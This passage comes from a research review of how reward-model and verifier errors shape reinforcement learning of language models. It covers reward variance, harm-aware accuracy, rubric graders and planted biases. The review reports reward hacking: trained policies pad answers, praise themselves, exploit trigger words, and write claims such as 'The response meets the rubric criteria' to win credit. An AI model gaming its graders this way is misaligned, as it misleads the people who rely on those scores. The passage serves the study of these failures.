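These PPO scores also leave out part of the harm, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each configuration. If a policy improved and then got worse, the table shows only its peak. A developer with reliable benchmarks could stop training at that point, but one who sees only the grader's scores wouldn't know when to stop.

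### When people judged the trained models

The earliest warnings came from work on direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy directly on preference data. A 2024 study of scaling laws for these algorithms found little relation between how accurately a policy's implied scores ranked answers and how good its own answers were. The policy is also the grader in these methods, so the finding is little help in choosing a separate reward model.

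Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested separate reward models and had people judge the results. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with another one. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in comparisons among the trained models and three unmodified ones.

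The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, while the original Llama scored 1178. Training with four of the nine reward models produced a model rated slightly below the original, though these differences are within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted these ratings best, with an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77. Spearman and Kendall correlations were almost useless as predictors. This doesn't contradict the findings of Wen and colleagues, who calculated these coefficients over answers to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues calculated them over the reward models' rankings of 20 chatbots, but the training required choosing between answers from the same model.

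Accuracy also had an advantage in this test, because the earlier votes and the final ratings came from the same website. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range, which makes any correlation unstable. But a developer choosing among the top entries on a leaderboard faces the same narrow range.

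### Ranking policies instead of answers

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a reward model can rank whole policies. The method takes examples of expert behaviour and of worse behaviour, and builds a series of policies that improve step by step from the worse to the expert. The reward model then scores what each policy does. The metric is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking and the known order.

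They tested it on a simulated robot and on a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door. In the grid world, the true reward scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for an irrelevant goal lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. An existing metric based on pairwise preferences gave all three rewards a perfect 1.0.

The new metric is clearly more sensitive to these flaws. But Wang and colleagues judged it by whether it ranked five rewards in the order they had designed, and didn't compare its scores with the results of training on each reward. The proof that each policy improves on the last also assumes a good estimate of how valuable the expert's actions are, which is hard to get from a few examples. How well the metric would work for language models remains unknown.

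### Nobody here tested RMSE or large overestimates

None of these studies tests whether RMSE or a measure of rare, large overestimates predicts the result of optimisation. Wen and colleagues could have tested RMSE by first rescaling the scores, since they had a gold-standard score for every answer.

A few of the measures come close to detecting rare large errors. Frick and colleagues calculated the squared difference in quality between the answer a reward model picked and the best one available. Their quality labels were only 0 or 1, so squaring changed nothing, and the measure is just how often the reward model picked a wrong answer when a correct one was available. They also found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This supports the idea that training exploits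 weak spots, but a weak category isn't the same as a rare large error. Wen and colleagues' best-of-5 measure uses the top-scoring answer, but five answers per prompt would seldom include one that the grader badly overrates.

These experiments also can't show whether a better metric should treat some errors as harmless, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) says existing metrics don't do. Malik and colleagues mention that how widely a reward model spreads its scores also influences training, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of accuracy. A direct test of RMSE or a tail measure would need graders with nearly equal pairwise accuracy but very different large errors, and a policy trained against each grader for long enough to encounter those errors.

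## Which grading errors do harm during training, and which do not?

Accuracy, correlation and RMSE treat every departure from the reference as an error. Policy gradient training depends more narrowly on how far apart the grader's scores are for the answers a policy is likely to write, and on which of those scores are above the policy's average. A policy can therefore learn very slowly from a grader that orders every pair correctly, while some of another grader's mistakes do no harm or even speed up learning.

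### Correct order but almost no spread

Theorists often study training with a simplified policy in which each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit. Raising an answer's logit makes it more likely relative to the others. Following the exact gradient changes each logit at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often, and their true qualities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Grader A scores them 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, which ranks every pair correctly. Grader B scores them 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which ranks one of the six pairs incorrectly. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 under grader A and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 under grader B. True quality initially rises eight times as fast under grader B, despite its ranking error.

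Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the reward variance. For one prompt, it is

reward variance = average of (score − policy's average score)²

where both averages are over the answers that the policy would write. It is 0.0005 for grader A and 0.05 for grader B. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount is at least

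constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the grader is. This is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement in the grader's score is at least proportional to the reward variance.

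Multiplying grader A's scores by ten would fix the problem in this example. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and rescaling the scores also amplifies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change their results. A grader may also be using its whole range already, but mostly on answers the policy never writes. For example, it might score gibberish at −1 and every fluent answer between 0.90 and 0.92.

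None of this affects best-of-n, where a grader with perfect order is always optimal.

### Less accurate graders that taught better

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated scores from a reward model called ArmoRM as the true quality of its answers. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the graders' scores were on a common scale.

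| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed grader raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate graders did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect graders raised true quality more than training on ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM's scores defined true quality. That advantage didn't last with longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect graders than with ArmoRM and could fall as the policy learned to exploit them.

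After one pass, the rise in true quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six graders, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general finding. Among the five trained graders, reward variance and accuracy on Pythia's own answers fall together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The best evidence that variance matters by itself comes from comparing ArmoRM with its squeezed copy.

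Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a grader that separates one model's typical answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. This may partly explain why mismatched reward models did badly in the RewardBench 2 experiments. High variance alone wasn't enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise along with that score.

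### How a mediocre answer can stall training

Other things matter besides order and spread. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (several of whom also worked on the reward variance paper), examines which answers gain probability during training. In one simulation, the best of five possible answers is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8, and three bad ones are worth −1 each. The table shows how fast each logit moves at the start of training, first when the grader reports true quality and then when it wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

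| Answer | Starting probability | Correct scores | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With correct scores, the policy's average score is 0 and the mediocre answer scores well above it. The policy writes the mediocre answer ten times as often as the best answer, so the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the best answer initially becomes less likely even though it has the highest score.

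As the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, its average score approaches 0.8. Sampling the mediocre answer again then barely raises its probability, and the best answer is too rare to affect the gradient much. If the best answer's probability has fallen to 1%, its logit rises at only about 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so training stalls until that answer slowly becomes more common again.

With the wrong score, the average is −0.9 and only the best answer scores above it, so training moves probability directly to that answer. The grader's large error on the policy's most common answer therefore makes learning faster.

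Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by correct scoring can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is p, the time needed grows at least in proportion to p^(−14/13) with correct scores, and at most in proportion to 1/p with the helpful error. The ratio of these bounds grows very slowly, increasing tenfold each time p falls by a factor of ten trillion. The real delay may be much longer than this proven minimum. In the simulations, it was obvious at starting probabilities of 5% to 15%.

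The example also shows a limit of using reward variance to predict how fast a policy learns. The initial variance is 0.82 with correct scores and 0.19 with the helpful error, yet the policy learns faster with the error. With correct scores, the variance collapses once the policy writes little except the mediocre answer.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

An error is usually harmless if the score stays below the policy's average. Suppose that average is 0.5, and the grader gives 0.3 to an answer worth 0.1 and 0.1 to an answer worth 0.2. The order is wrong, but both answers lose probability, as they should. If training follows the exact gradient, the average score never falls, so neither answer will later score above it. The exception is when the grader underrates the best available answer, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

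The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. With enough training, the policy may produce mostly that bad answer. But a bad answer can also do harm without getting the highest score. In the simulation above, suppose the common answer that the grader scores 0.8 is really worth −1. The best answer still scores highest, but the policy first moves to the bad one and can stay there for a long time. Checking only which answer scores highest would not reveal this error.

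These categories are less clear in a real language model, where answers share parameters and making one answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely. If the mediocre answer closely resembles the best one, giving it credit helps the policy find the best one, so the "helpful" low score becomes harmful. If the two answers pull the parameters in opposite directions, correct scores can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best answer. The score and the reference label are therefore not enough to classify an error.

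Partial credit can cause the stalling problem in practice. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both requirements in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because training with it depends on the model happening to write some fully correct responses. When the two requirements were about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work well.

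### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the harmless errors into a new metric, harm-aware accuracy. Take a set of answer pairs in which the reference prefers one answer and rejects the other. Ordinary pairwise accuracy requires the preferred answer to score higher. The new metric is more forgiving:

harm-aware accuracy = share of pairs in which the rejected answer's score < max(preferred answer's score, policy's average score)

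With a policy average of 0.5, scores of 0.1 for the preferred answer and 0.3 for the rejected one now count as correct. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 still count as an error, because training would push the policy towards the rejected answer. The evaluator has to estimate the average for each prompt, which the researchers did from ten sampled answers. One weakness is that a grader can score an excellent answer below the average and still be counted as correct.

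In the test, the researchers trained each of four small language models against each of 13 reward models, three times per pair. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. ArmoRM again supplied the true quality. The table gives the Spearman correlation, calculated from the published results, between each metric and the gain in true quality. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest value on each metric.

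| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy is clearly better for the two Llama models. For OLMo, both correlations are negative, and harm-aware accuracy leads to a slightly worse choice. For Qwen, the two metrics rank the reward models identically. Qwen is a base model without instruction training, and its average score is probably so low that few rejected answers fall below it.

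With 13 reward models, even the highest correlation, 0.39, has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8. The improvement also appeared with a second dataset and a second source of true quality, which is encouraging, but it doesn't make the metric a reliable way to choose a grader. Shang and colleagues found that giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. When they measured both kinds of accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts instead of the training prompts, the correlations with the gain in true quality were negative.

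Wen and colleagues found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between accuracy and the result of training, but their reward models differed mainly in label noise. The 13 reward models here came from different developers and had accuracies between 78% and 86%. In that narrow range, other differences between them can easily outweigh a few points of accuracy.

Accuracy did not reveal that one of the 13 reward models would badly damage Llama 1B. InternLM's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model ranked sixth on accuracy, at 82.8%, and gave OLMo the largest gain in true quality of any reward model. But Llama 1B lost 1.95 points when trained against it, while each of the other 12 reward models raised Llama 1B's quality by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the damaged model's answers to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the damage either. InternLM's score for Llama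 1B was 85.0%, the same as that of a Skywork reward model that worked well.

### Rare errors can be negligible and still be exploited

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on answers the policy rarely writes have almost no effect. The theorem's conditions reconcile this result with what is known about overoptimisation, in which rare overestimates do the damage.

Let p be the total starting probability of all the answers that the grader scores wrongly, and Δ the largest of those errors. Train one policy on the grader's scores and another on true quality, for the same time T. In the simplest model, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most

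½ × p × Δ × e^(10T)

The guarantee depends on the error's size as well as its frequency, and it weakens exponentially with training time. For p of one in a million and Δ = 1, the limit is 0.011 at T = 1. At T = 1.5 it is 1.6, which guarantees nothing because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Training has changed very little by then. In the five-answer example with the helpful error, the best answer's logit has risen by only about 0.15. The theorem also assumes scores between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover graders with heavy-tailed errors.

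The limit is a worst case. A grading error on a rare answer usually takes a long time to matter, so it can be negligible in a short run even if it would decide the outcome of a long one. Training changes an answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability, so the logit of a one-in-a-million answer barely moves at first. If the grader scores that answer highest and gives all others the same low score, the answer dominates after a time roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is its initial probability. Other high-scoring answers can delay this further.

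Best-of-n has a similar threshold. If the grader overrates a fraction p of answers, the candidates will probably include at least one of them once n reaches about 1/p. An error that occurs once in 10,000 answers hardly affects best-of-100, but it can determine the result of best-of-10,000 if it raises the answer's score enough for that answer to win.

Real training adds an element of luck, because the grader can only reward answers that the policy actually samples. The RLOO runs above sampled about 78,000 answers each:

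| Frequency of the error | Chance of appearing among 100 candidates | Expected appearances in a training run, if the frequency didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.08 |

Unlike best-of-n, training can make the policy produce more of the responses that a grader wrongly rewards. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but two of them quickly degraded the policy under PPO.

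Luck may also explain another InternLM result. When Shang and colleagues trained Llama 1B against that reward model on a second dataset, the change in true quality had a standard deviation of 0.92 across three runs, compared with at most 0.06 for any other reward model. Perhaps the policy found the same weakness in some runs but not others.

### From single answers to habits

The theorems about helpful errors and rare errors assume one prompt, exact gradients, very small training steps and a policy much simpler than a neural network. Razin and colleagues' time limit covers real language model architectures and many prompts, but it also assumes exact gradients. The experiments are more realistic, but they use models of at most a few billion parameters and another reward model in place of human preferences.

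Using a single prompt is probably the most important simplification. A particular long answer almost never appears twice, but a habit such as flattering the user can appear in answers to thousands of prompts. The relevant probability is then that of the habit, which may be far higher than that of any one answer. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which a reward-seeking strategy can start out very rare and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough.

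Grading errors that follow no pattern don't teach the policy a habit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a verifier that passes correct answers at one fixed rate and incorrect answers at another. As long as the first rate is higher, so that Youden's J is positive, the errors mainly slow learning down. If the first rate is lower, training makes the policy worse.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, concludes that the harm from a verifier's errors depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce them than on how often they occur. It describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

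*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a verifier that accepted wrong numerical answers close to the right one. Halving the accepted range, by keeping only the part above or only the part below the right answer, lowered the false positive rate at the start of training. But the trained models turned out worse, apparently because the verifier now rewarded them for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

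## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric grader?

Rubrics make grading errors easier to study because researchers can check each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used this to track two verifiers' mistakes through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) and once with a weaker, cheaper one (GPT-4o-mini), using the same settings in all four runs.

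They picked these verifiers after testing a longer list on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. The reference labels were the majority votes of their three-model panel.

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
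| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The error columns are shares of all criteria, so the three figures for each field add up to about 100%.

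### How much of the newly won credit is wrong?

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts. They looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the verifier had marked as unmet at the previous check but now marked as met. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

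If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The rate probably understates the problem because it counts only the criteria that every panel member rejects.

| Run | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all criteria | As a share of all credits (estimate) | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 36% | 39%, rising to 65% |
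| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 44% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 18% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 17% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Over all of training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini grading larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

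HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, is a check that uses neither the verifiers nor the panel. GPT-4.1 graded the policy's answers to 1,000 of its prompts. With the strong verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. With the weak one, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports that this policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from the published scores is 19%. Even so, the policy finished clearly above its starting score. It ended 0.015 points below its peak and 0.039 points below the policy trained with the strong verifier, so regret was larger than the drop from the peak. Each verifier had only one run in each field, so some of this difference could be luck.

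GPT-4o-mini's scores gave no warning, because they were highest at or near the last checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no grader. The policy writes answers while seeing the rubric, and a program calculates how much less likely the same policy would be to write them without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

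### What the agreement score hid

In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10% of criteria before training, yet 39% of the first new credits were wrong. Much of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of all criteria and the second is a share of credits. According to the panel, the untrained model's answers met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. Out of 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would miss 6.8 of the 25 that are met and wrongly credit 10.3 others, so 36% of its 28.5 credits would be wrong. This is an estimate, because the figure of a quarter comes from different prompts and a slightly different voting rule. Most of the verdicts behind the 83% agreement are correct rejections, which give the policy no credit. A developer could have seen the problem before training by calculating precision from the same labels.

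The rise to 65% comes from selection, and precision wouldn't have predicted it. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers. One states this fact, four say only that pregnancy changes the blood, and the verifier credits all five. The average credit is 5/16, so each of the five is reinforced with a weight of 1 − 5/16 = 11/16. Together, the four vague answers get four times as much reinforcement as the correct one. A small model may not know many more facts, but it can easily learn to mention the right topics. As it runs out of real improvements, a growing share of its new credits will be for criteria its answers don't meet.

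The mistakes in the experiment fit this account. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the verifier gave each of 53,447 wrong credits, then sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. These shares hardly changed during training and were similar for both verifiers. Training made the same kinds of mistakes more frequent, so a careful reading of the wrong credits given to the untrained model's answers would have shown which kinds to expect.

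The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its rise. Criteria that an answer truly meets tend to get credit at every check, so they seldom count as new. Even an unchanged policy would get some new credits between checks, and a larger share of these would be wrong than of its credits overall. The strong verifier's steady rate of 15% to 21% therefore isn't clear evidence that the policy was exploiting it.

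*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for models that answer questions about images. It calculates what share of the outputs that score higher than those of the model before reinforcement learning are considered reward hacking by a stronger judge. In several settings this share was higher than among all outputs, so the gains in score were concentrated on bad answers.

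### Why false positives and false negatives belong apart

If the verifier in the pregnancy example makes the opposite mistake and rejects all 16 answers, including the correct one, they all get the same score on this criterion. The criterion then has no effect on training. The policy misses a chance to learn the fact, but it doesn't learn a bad habit either.

Agreement weights these two mistakes equally, which can change which verifier looks better. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B does (91.0% against 90.4%), but it wrongly gives credit about 1.5 times as often (7.7% against 5.0%). If false credit is the main danger in training, GPT-OSS-20B is the better choice, though nobody has tested this by training a policy against each verifier.

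There is some direct evidence that generous verifiers do more harm than harsh ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, where a computer can work out exactly which facts mattered. Training on the exact score raised the quality of explanations from 0.73 to 0.87. One flawed verifier checked only that the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. The model trained against it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell to 0.67. Among verifiers equally likely to prefer the worse of two explanations, generous ones did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. They also did more damage in a repeat of the experiment, but the uncertainty was too large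 to confirm by how much.

Random errors don't show the same asymmetry. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random mistakes to rewards based on unit tests for code. The best result was 0.896 with 50% of good programs wrongly failed and 5% of bad ones wrongly passed, and 0.878 with those rates swapped. These are single runs, and the paper concludes that they don't establish that either kind of error is generally preferable. When both error rates were 50%, the result was 0.781.

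False negatives can also do lasting harm if they follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, and the loss didn't show up in its overall accuracy or abstention rate.

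Even a separate false positive rate doesn't measure whether a grader's mistakes have something in common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept that rate fixed by having the verifier accept exactly one wrong answer on each of 64 prompts, and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. The more prompts shared it, the more the policy exploited it. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, because a habit learned on one prompt could no longer spread to the others.

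A verifier's rejections can also be far more reliable than its approvals. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems. Its rejections were almost always right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers.

The Scale AI experiment can't show how much each kind of error contributed, because GPT-4o-mini made more false positives and more false negatives than GPT-OSS-120B. Two verifiers are also too few to determine how either error rate relates to the outcome of training. Exploitation may grow steadily as verifiers get worse, or it may rise sharply once agreement falls below some point between 76% and 92%.

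### A higher rubric score for a worse answer

A policy can also get a high score even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the medical policy trained on the strong verifier. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it.

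On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain and only 9% for errors or other faults it should avoid. During training, the answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

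No agreement metric computed within the rubric can reveal this failure. A verifier that matched the panel on every criterion would have an accuracy of 100%, a kappa of 1 and an exploitation rate of 0, but it would still reward the longer, less accurate answers. The HealthBench score also comes from a rubric, so it has the same limitation. Training with the strong verifier raised that score by almost half, while the panel's average rubric-free rating of the answers to HealthBench prompts fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

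A stronger verifier still helped. In medicine, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.95 points with the strong verifier and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure with a different training grader. A policy trained on ordinary rubric scores beat the original model in only 3.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, and its answers were almost four times as long. A second policy, whose reward also penalised unnecessary or false sentences, won 68% of comparisons and covered only slightly less of the rubric (32.5% against 35.7%).

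These win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Both studies told the judge to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. When Ryu and colleagues tried different instructions, one policy's win rate rose from 21% to 89%, but they didn't report a new result for the policy trained on ordinary rubric scores. Neither study had people compare the answers, so the direction of the finding is more credible than its size.

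### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer on the rubric, and a second added 0.5 points if the answer had a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of these four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health.

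The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table shows when exploitation began and, for the first 60 steps, the odds of finding the feature in good answers divided by the odds in poor answers (the odds ratio). A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
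| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessings | VerInstruct | Not given | Not within the run |
| Format | HealthBench | Not given | Not within the run |

Although the bonus was the same size in every run, one policy began exploiting it after 68 steps and another after 478. Features that appeared alongside good work were usually exploited sooner, probably because training reinforced both together. The Spearman correlation between the odds ratio and the starting step is −0.83, but this is based on only six runs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion about verifiers that accept wrong answers containing a trigger word. In that setting, the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the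 word and how strongly its use correlated with correct answers.

The policy may have exploited the other two biases with longer training, since Wang and colleagues suggest that blessings and the required format were rare in those datasets. A short training run therefore can't show that a bias is safe.

The damage also varied. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, while the policies that exploited certain words or blessings still scored slightly above the original model. *Checking the Checkers* reports a wider range from planted triggers. Rewarding wrong answers that contained "python" cut a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this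 damage, because the model didn't learn to exploit it.

### A cheap judge and a gold judge

In *Rubric Dropout*, another Scale AI study, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a natural bias over a longer run. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the policy's answers to a harder set of HealthBench prompts. They treated its scores as the gold standard.

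The gold score and GPT-4o-mini's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Constant leniency in GPT-4o-mini could explain a large gap between the scores, but Yang and colleagues point out that it can't make one score fall while the other rises. The gold judge's errors might also have changed as the policy's style changed, so they examined the individual criteria. The errors were almost all in one direction. On the medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini credited about 40% of the criteria when the gold judge did not, while the opposite disagreement never exceeded 3.1% in their breakdown. Late in training, many answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

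As a remedy, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick earns credit every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The gold score still fell after its peak.

A policy's earlier training also affects how far it exploits a judge. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on science questions with the same judge and rubrics. One had first learned by imitating complete answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric. It began to write things like "The response meets the rubric criteria" in place of the required content, and the judge gave full marks to one such answer. When the same judge regraded the suspicious answers with an added instruction not to give credit for such claims, the policy's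 average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other policy had first learned from the teacher's feedback on its own answers, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge's agreement score on the original model's answers would have been the same for both policies.

### How developers choose a training grader

Developers often check a grader on a small sample of answers from before training. *R^3* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, compared its judge with people on 100 answers from the untrained model. The judge agreed with the human majority on 90 answers (kappa 0.84, Pearson correlation 0.98), and the paper concludes that the reward is reliable. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) chose its judge by Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with lawyers' ratings on 200 cases, and also considered cost.

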